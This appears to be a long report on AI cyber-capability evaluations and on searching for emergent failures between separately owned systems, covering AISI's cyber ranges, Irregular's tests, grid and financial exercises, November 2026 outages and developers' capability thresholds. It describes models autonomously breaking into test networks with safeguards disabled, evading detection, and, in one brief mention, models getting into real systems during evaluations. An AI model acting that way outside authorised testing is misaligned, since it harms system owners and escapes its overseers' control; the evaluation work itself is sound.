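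Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so the result is weak evidence of how it would have handled industrial equipment. By May the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

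With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck, although the first completion of Cooling Tower suggests that the newer version was better.

AISI also gives models shorter, self-contained security tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were part of a faster one. Its longest task took an expert 12 hours, and the two models succeeded at nearly all of the long tasks, so the test could barely measure any further improvement.

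*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses an assessment on the 32-step range, published in July by AISI and its US counterpart. The paper concludes that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is no longer limited to a few closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

These results come from small networks with no defenders, where the model already had a way in. The designers had also planted the weaknesses and made sure a route existed, so the model was only rediscovering it. This was still demanding, because the model had to string dozens of steps together without a map.

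### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI then built a range without one, called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and has separately secured parts for corporate, management and research systems. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network had stronger controls than The Last Ones, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines.

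*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models were given only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. They had a computer with access to the network, but no login details for the company's systems and no internet access.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the range in every run that finished, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

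| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes out of twelve is a strong result but does not prove near-perfect reliability, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would solve all 12 about one time in 20. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

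AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Building a test and passing it are different tasks, so these times don't show whether the model is faster than human experts, whom AISI did not time.

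The models' methods are more relevant to emergent failures than their speed. AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned across systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A search that can investigate how an unfamiliar system behaves has a chance of noticing a new kind of interaction, which a search limited to variations on known weaknesses will miss.

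### How far the Zero Energy result goes

AISI lists many reasons for caution about these results. It disabled the cyber safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit this sort of work, so the results do not describe the public versions. No human or AI defenders watched the network or responded to the models' actions. AISI also turned off some built-in Windows protections that did not work well on the range's virtual machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

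The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network is harder to attack because it offers fewer ways in, but also easier to navigate.

The range also had an error in its network settings, which let the models reach protected internal services without first having to break in. AISI says the models in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test starting from outside and starting from a foothold.

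This error makes the result a weaker measure of how well agents can break in from outside. Expert designers had left an unintended path open in a network they fully controlled, and they could fix it themselves once they knew about it. Designers modeling a system whose parts belong to several owners would be even more likely to get some settings wrong, and less able to check them.

Some of these caveats matter less for a search than for an attack. An agent doesn't need to avoid detection when the owner has invited it to look for weaknesses, and the owner can ask for access to a model with fewer restrictions. The models may also be able to do more than these results show, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide might help. The size of the network and the error in its settings matter for both searches and attacks.

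An unplanned route through Zero Energy is harder to find than a planted one, and it counts as an unknown failure in a test system. The individual weaknesses were less clearly new, because updates were missing and the software makers could already have fixed some of the flaws that the models used.

### AISI's own cloud platform

A simulated company can be easier to break into than a real one, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models on a staging copy of the cloud platform its own researchers use. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise. The copy is separate from the live platform and contains no real data, but it has the same setup and detection systems.

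AISI's staff used the models in three ways. A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported problems. An autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access to the copy and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. A security researcher worked with a model, approving each action and following up the best leads by hand.

Both methods that used the running system found a serious weakness that nobody at AISI had known about. It let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data, and exploiting it took five independent steps. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find the weakness. It also affected the live platform, and AISI fixed it.

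Code review produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" problems, and also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate trade-offs by AISI. In other cases, another part of the code already prevented the harm, and the model had not checked for this. Code review was the quickest method to set up, but it took the most human time.

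The difference makes sense because a report based on reading code is a prediction that someone has to check, while an agent that has reached forbidden data on a running system has already tested its prediction. AISI could test predictions this way because it could copy its whole platform and let an agent try to break into the copy. No single owner can do that with a system of systems.

In the same exercise, the platform's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced one detected some of its aggressive behaviour.

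This result comes close to the hardest of the three levels of achievement. The failure was unknown, it existed in a real system, and AISI confirmed it on a copy. It falls short because no second owner had to cooperate. The platform runs on Amazon's cloud, but the weakness was in how AISI had configured its own part, and AISI could find and fix it without asking Amazon to change anything.

### Real products in FrontierCyber

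Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, moves further from simulation in its FrontierCyber tests. Each test gives a model a security objective against current software or hardware that anyone can buy or install. Irregular does not plant flaws or set out a route to the objective. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up, so success does not always mean that the model found a new flaw.

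In *Irregular's Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test carried out with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

The difficulty ratings did not predict the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. People rate difficulty by what a person would find hard, and models may have different strengths. This makes it harder to use such results to predict how a model would do on a new kind of task, such as finding an interaction between systems with different owners.

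GPT-6 Astra found several previously unreported flaws in products that included a widely used database system, a common web browser and a modern phone. Irregular is reporting them to the affected companies and projects. In the browser test, however, Irregular had switched off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to get past.

These weaknesses are in real products, so they are stronger evidence than anything found in a simulated company. But each published example concerns a single product that its maker can repair, like most weaknesses fuzzing has found.

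Irregular's other tests included ten long scenarios that required planning and recovery from setbacks. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored almost the same at avoiding detection, 52% and 51%. For an owner who wants weaknesses found, getting better at completing long tasks is more useful than getting better at avoiding detection.

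### Where agents were unreliable

Other tests gave less impressive results. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications with a total of 110 known weaknesses, and on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the weaknesses came from real software, and the researchers created others. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that started from a foothold inside a network.

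The researchers then gave the systems hints. The hints for the web tasks first named the vulnerable pages, then the type of weakness on each. The hints for the network tasks first described the layout, then particular known flaws. With more concrete hints, the best system's success rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Finding the right place to look was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the system still failed at most tasks.

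Liu and colleagues report that the systems often missed parts of an application that no visible link led to, gave different results from run to run, and failed at long chains of steps. They also triggered honeypots, which are decoy machines whose only purpose is to reveal intruders. But some found weaknesses that were not part of the test, including previously unknown ones in popular software.

GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so a model can look fairly capable on one range and weak on another, although the tasks, budgets and scaffolds all differed. GPT-6 Astra and its successor are much stronger, and their perfect record on Zero Energy suggests that instability between runs is less of a problem than it was in June 2026. However, no one seems to have published either model's results on AgentCyberRange, and results from a single range cannot show that the other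 weaknesses are gone.

When an agent searches for failures, the areas it misses are more worrying than the chains it fails to complete. A failed chain can succeed on the next attempt, but an agent that overlooks part of the system may do so every time, and its report will look the same as if that part were safe. Rezaei and colleagues estimated undiscovered failures in power grids by drawing repeatedly from a well-defined set of outages, but an agent that chooses its own path through a network doesn't provide such a set.

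### From breaking in to finding instability

These results are good evidence that agents can explore an unfamiliar system, apply what they learn on one machine to another, and combine several weaknesses into an outcome that the designers did not foresee. Searching for emergent failures requires all of these abilities. However, the results do not show that the same agents could find such failures if given the task, because the evaluations differ from that task in important ways.

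Ownership is the most obvious difference. AISI built every machine in its ranges, owned the cloud platform it tested and could reset or repair anything. The parts of Zero Energy were secured separately, but none had an owner with different aims or secrets. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026, models from four companies, including Google and OpenAI, got into real systems during evaluations. Those incidents show that agents can get into other owners' systems, but the agents were not searching for failures that span different owners' systems.

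The goal was also different. The agents were trying to gain access, which makes a convenient oracle because a program can check whether they have reached the protected data. An agent with access to every data centre in northern Virginia before the event of July 2024 could have read the rule for counting voltage dips at every site that used one. But the rule doesn't give anyone access, so an agent looking for access would have had no reason to report it.

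An agent breaking into a system also tends to get feedback as it goes, much as a fuzzer does from code coverage, because each success gives it access to another machine or file. Some emergent failures provide much less feedback. An agent that tried a few traffic surges, each slightly too short to cause a lasting overload, might see no sign that it was close.

The simulated networks also had little of the traffic that builds queues, triggers retries or synchronises timers. Zero Energy, for example, had no real users. An agent could have explored it for months without seeing a metastable failure, because there was nothing to sustain one. Adding realistic traffic from several organisations would make a range much more expensive to build and harder to reset.

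A subtler difference is how likely the events have to be. A route into a network is a problem even if it takes five strange steps, because an attacker will take them on purpose. An emergent failure has to be something that could happen while the owners go about their normal business. Tests of aircraft collision avoidance therefore rewarded the search for choosing likely disturbances. The cyber ranges had no such reward, so an agent that searches the same way in a simulated power market might break it by doing something no real trader would do.

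The most direct evidence about interactions is less encouraging than the cyber results. The agents in the SREGym tests never fully diagnosed a metastable failure, even one already under way. But they ran on models from before GPT-6 Astra, and a model that can form and test hypotheses about a hostile network might well do better. Testing the newer models on the same overloads would be a fairly easy way to find out.

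## Access, disclosure and repair when no one owns the whole

The AI Security Institute could inspect, reset and repair its cyber ranges, but nobody can do all that with a whole financial market, or with a power grid and all the data centres connected to it. Even a very good search program is of limited use in these systems unless the owners cooperate. If someone finds a flaw in how two owners' systems interact, it may be unclear whom to tell and who should change what.

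### Why searchers can't get in

Most owners have ordinary reasons for keeping details private. Manufacturers treat the software in grid controllers as a trade secret, and CSnake was developed without access to Amazon's code. A trading firm would lose money if its rivals knew its algorithm, and a bank would help thieves if it published its network settings.

Researchers can rarely test other people's systems without asking, because many countries make it a crime to access someone else's computer without permission, and anyone who injects faults into a live service may have to pay for the damage. Some owners offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, added such clauses to its guidance on disclosing flaws, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded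 to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. But an owner can make this promise only for its own systems, so a test that involves several owners needs permission from each of them.

Even with permission to search, a searcher has to know which systems depend on which. Companies usually know their own suppliers, but often not their suppliers' suppliers, and some dependencies are circular. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, note that AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, while the data centres that run AI need power, water and telecommunications. A grid operator's records would list a data centre as a customer, but might not show that software the operator relies on runs there.

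A search that benefits many companies may also be hard to fund. Suppose a search costs £1 million and would save 50 companies £200,000 each, or £10 million in total. The search is well worth doing, but no single company would pay for it. A government could, though its priorities may change. In 2025, the Trump administration eliminated the US framework for protecting critical infrastructure, which experts and infrastructure operators criticised. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a new one in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

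### The Bank of England's joint exercise

In June 2023 the UK's central bank launched an exercise to find out how a whole financial system would react to a shock. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. The Bank of England (2024) describes it as the first of its kind in the world. It had four main steps:

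1. The Bank collected data on how changes in prices would affect each firm, and used a model to help design the scenario.
2. In the first round, the investment firms worked out what the scenario would do to them each day and how they would respond. The banks described how they would treat these clients. All the firms estimated the payments they would owe one another.
3. The Bank compared the answers and looked for places where one firm was counting on something that another did not intend to do.
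4. In the second round, it told firms about these mismatches, made the scenario harsher to reflect their combined actions, and asked what they would now do differently.

The scenario lasted ten working days. A geopolitical crisis raised interest rates on UK government bonds (gilts) by 1.15 percentage points, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaulted.

The clearest mismatch concerned repo deals, which work like secured loans. A fund sells bonds to a bank for cash and agrees to buy them back later. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent cash needs. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks had the money but worried that borrowers might default. Each bank's caution was sensible, and each fund's plan made sense if its bank was willing to lend.

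This did little harm in the scenario because few funds needed extra repo. In a worse crisis, funds that unexpectedly could not borrow might sell assets instead and push prices down further.

Firms also misjudged how much margin they would have to hand over as security against possible losses. Among the banks and other firms that deal directly with clearing houses, the median prediction for the increase in one kind, called initial margin, was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. Many had assumed that margin would rise as much as it had in recent crises, but the clearing houses' models already included those crises, so another similar shock changed their requirements very little. Overestimating was the safer error in this case, but the Bank warns that the same assumption could lead firms to underestimate margin in a different crisis.

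The most serious failure in the exercise was in the corporate bond market. Many pension schemes invest in funds that borrow to hold more gilts. When gilt prices fell, these funds used up their reserves and asked the schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild them. Many schemes had agreed in advance to sell certain assets in this situation, including corporate bonds, whatever the price. Sellers of all kinds tried to sell about £7.5 billion of corporate bonds, but banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. The Bank called the result a "jump to illiquidity", meaning that sellers could find enough buyers only if prices fell sharply.

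This fits the definition of an emergent failure well, because everyone did what they had planned. But it was not self-sustaining. The Bank found no evidence that the fall in corporate bond prices would cause large further sales.

People did most of the searching. The Bank tried one scenario and revised it once in response to the results, while an automated search might try thousands. The Bank plans to invest in its own modelling, which could make more trials possible. But the repo mismatch came to light by asking the funds what they expected and the banks what they intended, and a model would not have shown it unless its builders had recorded the two separately.

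The answers may still have been wrong, because firms were predicting their own behaviour. The Bank notes that a bank might be more cautious in a real crisis. The results also went out of date quickly. In the exercise's October 2023 snapshot, hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market, but about a year later they were borrowing around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock in October 2024, combined with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could add up to £5 billion of gilt sales to the £4.7 billion in the exercise. The extra sales would have used up the banks' remaining willingness to buy.

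The Bank was also preparing a repair of its own, a facility to lend directly to eligible insurers, pension schemes and funds if the gilt market stopped working properly. These loans could fill the gap without requiring any bank to take risks it considered unwise. Few other systems of systems have an organisation that can both question the owners and intervene itself.

A second exercise, on private markets, began in December 2025, and the Bank published its scenario the following June.

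### Grid exercises and dependency models

North American power companies hold a joint exercise called GridEx every two years. In November 2023, more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations spent two days practising how to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* lists gas companies, telecommunications companies and the US and Canadian governments among the participants. SecurityWeek reports that more than 370 organisations joined the next exercise in November 2025.

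GridEx relies on people even more than the Bank's exercise does. The organisers write an attack and the participants respond to it, so the exercise mainly tests whether they can coordinate a recovery. It might show that two companies are counting on the same repair crew, or that a gas supplier does not know whom to call. It probably would not reveal a rule like the one for counting voltage dips that disconnected Virginia's data centres in July 2024, unless an organiser already knew about the rule and wrote it into the scenario. The exercise does lead to proposed repairs, and the report on the 2025 exercise makes recommendations to power companies, governments and other infrastructure sectors (American Public Power Association, 2026).

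The US Energy Department is trying to automate more of the work. Its officials say AI is helping to find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). Argonne National Laboratory, one of the department's research centres, has modelled such dependencies for years.

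Argonne National Laboratory's earlier tool, PRIIA, used a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of nodes instead of just two. A hypergraph can represent, for example, a hospital that shuts down only if it loses grid power, generator fuel and road access together. The drawback is the large number of possible combinations, as with grid outages. Argonne hoped that better algorithms would reduce both the labour of tracking so many dependencies and the uncertainty in the results.

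Argonne's approach comes closest to automated search, but a model of dependencies is only the input to a search. It is unclear from the officials' general statement how much of this work AI now does, or whether it has found a failure that the owners did not know about. People also still have to supply real data about the systems, so the problem of access remains.

### Whom to tell about a flaw between owners

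Someone who finds a security flaw in a product usually tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing anything. Earlier disclosure guidance mostly assumed only these two parties. FIRST wrote its multi-party guidelines for flaws that may affect many manufacturers and technologies at once, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST releases updated coordination principles for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*.

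FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) sets out six principles. The parties should establish processes and relationships early, communicate clearly and consistently, and build trust. They should limit everyone's exposure, respond quickly if details come out too soon, and use a coordinator where appropriate. A coordinator is an organisation that contacts the affected parties and helps them agree on timing, as CERT/CC did for the traffic loops between internet servers.

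Deciding how many parties to tell about a flaw is hard because owners who aren't told cannot prepare, but each extra recipient might leak it. If 20 companies know about the flaw and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The finder may not even know which companies made the affected products, as with most of the servers in the traffic-loop study.

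The guidelines fit best when many companies share a flawed piece of software and each has to fix its own copy, and less well when the failure is emergent. An earlier draft, FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016), sorted reports into cases ranging from "no vulnerability" to a flaw that attackers exploit before the manufacturer knows about it. A failure caused by two products that both work as designed could easily be classed as "no vulnerability", and then nobody would have to act.

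Even if everyone agrees there is a problem, they may disagree about who should fix it. In Virginia, the utility could change how its lines try to reconnect, or the data centres could change how they count voltage dips. Either change might be enough, but whoever makes it bears the cost and may create a new risk for itself. The 2020 guidelines can't settle such a dispute, since they are only recommendations written for companies that make products, and a utility or a pension scheme might never have heard of them.

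### The US outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within about a week. Many people feared a cyberattack, but officials denied it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told lawmakers that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

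Another explanation soon spread. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Sun that, in private talks with members of Congress, bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had blamed the outages on hurried fixes for flaws found by AI. Stanciuc (2026) repeats this account in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but says her publication had not independently verified it.

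The public explanations are more varied.

| Organisation affected | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (email and other services) | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load | Microsoft |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data | US officials |
| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" | Chase |
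| Apple | An internal update | Apple |
| NSA (classified network) | Hurried fixes for flaws found by AI | Anonymous sources |

Microsoft's explanation is the most detailed. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage of 12 November to a defect that affected only the configuration of Windows used by the company's email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging program Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. The service could normally have handled all three together, but with the defect present, servers stopped responding. The maintenance may have included security fixes, but the report's summary does not attribute the outage to a hurried fix. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reported that the defect was about three months old, so no patch that week had introduced it.

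The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* confirms that the agency stopped flights across the country as a precaution because of a "technical problem" at about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November. Officials' account of the cables suggests a mismatch between new and old equipment, with no obvious connection to AI. Apple's update could have been a security fix, and a security fix could have introduced Chase's bug, but neither company's brief explanation confirms this.

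The organisations' statements confirm that technical changes contributed to some of the outages, but they do not confirm the popular account that AI found flaws and the organisations hurried to patch them. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, goes well beyond this evidence. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything".

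Several outages in a week can easily look connected when they are not. Suppose the US averages two outages a week that are big enough for national news, and that they happen independently. About 5% of weeks, or two or three a year, would then have five or more. The figure of two is invented, but outages would cluster by chance at any reasonable rate. Journalists also pay more attention to the fourth outage in a week than they would if it happened alone.

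The outages could still share an underlying cause if a rush to install security fixes made all of them more likely. Each would have its own immediate cause, as Clayton said. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Stanciuc. If each fix had the same small chance of causing an outage, there would be about eight times as many outages from this source. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence from the organisations about what they were installing and why.

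The outages also show that full access does not guarantee finding a failure. Microsoft owned the servers and the software, but the newer servers in use were more vulnerable than those in its test laboratories, iTnews reported. Repairs to systems with several owners are even harder to test, because the company making the change usually can't try it on the other owners' systems. Chase's bug also caused online delays at several other large banks.

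Arun Sundararajan, another professor at New York University, told ABC News that finding flaws had improved dramatically but correcting them had not kept pace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* warns that large companies can afford to fix flaws quickly, while many smaller organisations and government agencies may lack the money or skills. It also argues that preventing a serious attack is worth a delayed flight. That may be right for dangerous flaws, but it is a weaker reason to rush fixes for failures that no attacker is trying to cause.

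### Whether to build a central map

No fund or bank could have found the repo mismatch in its own records, which is a strong argument for pooling information. A central organisation with a complete map of dependencies could look for such mismatches continuously, and an automated search could try far more combinations than any exercise.

But the same map would show an attacker where a small amount of damage would spread furthest. Argonne National Laboratory (2019) warned in a fact sheet about its own modelling that adversaries can study how infrastructure fits together and plan attacks on several sites at once. Leaving the map with a government might not keep it safe. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the CIA, the FBI, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security among the victims of recent hacks.

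The Bank of England's exercise suggests a compromise. The Bank collected detailed answers to a limited set of questions, mostly published totals for each type of firm, and removed the scales from one chart to protect firms' anonymity. Because financial positions change quickly, a stolen copy of the answers would soon become much less useful. A map of power lines and pipes would stay accurate for much longer, so it would be more dangerous to keep.

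On this evidence, the case for occasional exercises with a limited purpose looks stronger than the case for a permanent map of everything. But a limited exercise finds only what its questions cover. The Bank asked about repo because it already knew that repo mattered. Before August 2019, someone planning a similar exercise for the British grid might never have thought to ask how a train's software would respond to a dip in frequency.

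Pendleton and colleagues focus on an earlier stage. They want governments and companies to start applying established ways of managing the risks of new technology to AI in critical infrastructure now, before the systems become too expensive to change. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating security problems that continue today. The comparison is reasonable, and an owner who records a dependency when creating it saves someone else from having to search for it later. But owners can only record the dependencies they recognise. The engineers who set Virginia's data centres to count voltage dips were protecting their own equipment, and probably did not think of the setting as something the grid depended on.

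## What capability evaluations should measure

AI developers test their models to decide when to strengthen safeguards. In cybersecurity, these tests mostly measure how well a model can break into a protected target. A model could become much better at finding failures between separately owned systems without scoring higher on these tests. Published tests already include most of the measures needed to detect such progress, but no one appears to have applied those measures to a system with several owners.

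### What current thresholds ask

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to extra precautions. OpenAI calls its highest cybersecurity level "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and develop working attacks that use them, without human help.
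- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached it, the first model to do so.

Some of the strongest evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how experts gave the model a browser's source code and told it to find a way in. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

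OpenAI also considered three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. Each involves an attack by a person or the model.

Other developers' thresholds are similar. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, compares the thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. Where a company has several levels, the table gives the highest.

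| Company | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network unaided, exploit critical new flaws before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread losses through fraud |
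| Microsoft | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or help experts develop new strategies against well-protected targets |
| OpenAI | Meet either condition of the Critical level |

The Forum finds that most frameworks use versions of two tests. The first is whether a model greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second is whether it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

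None of these thresholds mentions failures that arise when systems interact, even though each works as intended. Google DeepMind's comes closest because it refers to the scale of the harm, but the harm still has to come from an attack. Some frameworks also cover unintentional hazards from a model's cyber abilities. The Forum lists only thresholds that its members broadly agree on, so a company may consider interactions between systems elsewhere.

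There is a reasonable case for leaving such failures out of the thresholds, which exist mainly to prevent misuse, because the systems' owners have the most use for a search for accidental failures. But someone who knew how two systems interacted badly might be able to cause a failure without exploiting a security flaw in either. Safeguards designed only to detect exploits could miss this.

### New failures and planted ones

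Tests with known flaws are easy to score, but a high score may come partly from memory. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to use the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

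OpenAI therefore built another version from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. The testers already knew about these flaws, but during the test the model also found and used two that nobody had reported, which is better evidence that it can discover new flaws.

Some scoring rules give no credit for exploiting a new flaw. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, each based on a known flaw, and a model succeeds only if a judging agent confirms that it used that flaw. The rule prevents shortcuts, but a model that gets in through a new flaw fails the task.

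Nobody has a complete list of emergent failures against which to score a search. Evaluators can recreate a past event, which tests only rediscovery, or leave the search open, as AISI did with Zero Energy. In an open search, someone has to judge afterwards whether a finding is new. This can be difficult even with one developer. ACAS X's developers, for example, already knew about its three-aircraft problem. With several owners, one may have known about its part of a problem for years without realising that it mattered to anyone else.

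### Simple methods as a baseline

A new finding is less impressive if a much simpler method would have produced it. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for power grids in *PowerAgentBench-SS*. They gave AI agents a test grid with 46 lines and transformers, which can fail in 1,035 pairs. The agents had to identify the 20 pairs whose loss would do the most damage, mainly by overloading other lines, but could check only 80 pairs in a simulator.

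The researchers had simulated every pair themselves and gave credit only for pairs that an agent had checked and reported. They repeated the test on eight variants of the grid with different patterns of supply and demand.

| Method | Average share of the 20 worst pairs found | Severity of the worst pair checked, relative to the worst overall |
|---|---|---|
| Check the pairs carrying the most power | 51.9% | 100% |
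| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 96.1% |
| Combine three simple rankings | 22.5% | 100% |
| Rank pairs by an estimate of flows after the loss | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Check pairs at random | 7.9% | 93.2% |
| Command-R | 1.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.3% | 83.0% |
| Choose lines at well-connected points | 0% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 did nearly four times as well as random checking but much worse than the simplest sensible rule. One of its tools was a ranking by load, so it could have matched the best result by working down that list. Its results varied widely across the eight variants. Qwen3.5 exactly matched the ranking by estimated flows, apparently because it only checked that tool's top candidates.

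The last column shows how much the choice of measure matters. Random checking found a pair that was, on average, 93% as severe as the worst pair. If the test had only required finding one serious failure, nearly every method would have looked good.

Mylonas and colleagues did not intend the test as a final ranking of models, and GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest. GPT-6 Astra might well beat the simple rule. But without the rule for comparison, GPT-5.5's 30% would have looked like a clear success.

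Cost figures also depend on the comparison. Irregular estimated that each success with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. This shows progress between models, but not whether either is cheaper than a conventional program or a human expert. Controlled trials, in which some people work with AI and others without it, come closer to making that comparison. The Frontier Model Forum lists them among the established methods, though they measure how much a model helps a person, not how well it searches alone.

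### Confirmed findings, false alarms and missed dangers

Published confirmation rates measure different things. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the candidate flaws they reviewed that Anthropic's models had found, while the software's developers had confirmed five of the 15 cascades CSnake reported. A security firm can reproduce a flaw without asking the owner, but only the owner can judge whether a slowdown is a failure or an accepted trade-off.

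The more owners a failure involves, the less likely they are to all confirm it. If a failure spans three companies, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing to check its part, all three will check only about one such finding in eight (0.5³), however good the search was. A low confirmation rate may therefore be due more to owners declining to check than to a poor agent.

False alarms matter because experts spend time checking them. If each report takes an expert two hours to check and 14% of reports are genuine, roughly CSnake's rate, finding one genuine report takes about 14 hours on average. If 94% are genuine, it takes just over two hours. Cybersecurity Dive reports that many experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology thought it highly problematic to rely on AI systems without detailed human checking.

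A missed danger could be worse than a false alarm, and it is harder to count. Mylonas and colleagues propose a "false-safe rate":

dangerous cases that the agent did not both check and report / all dangerous cases

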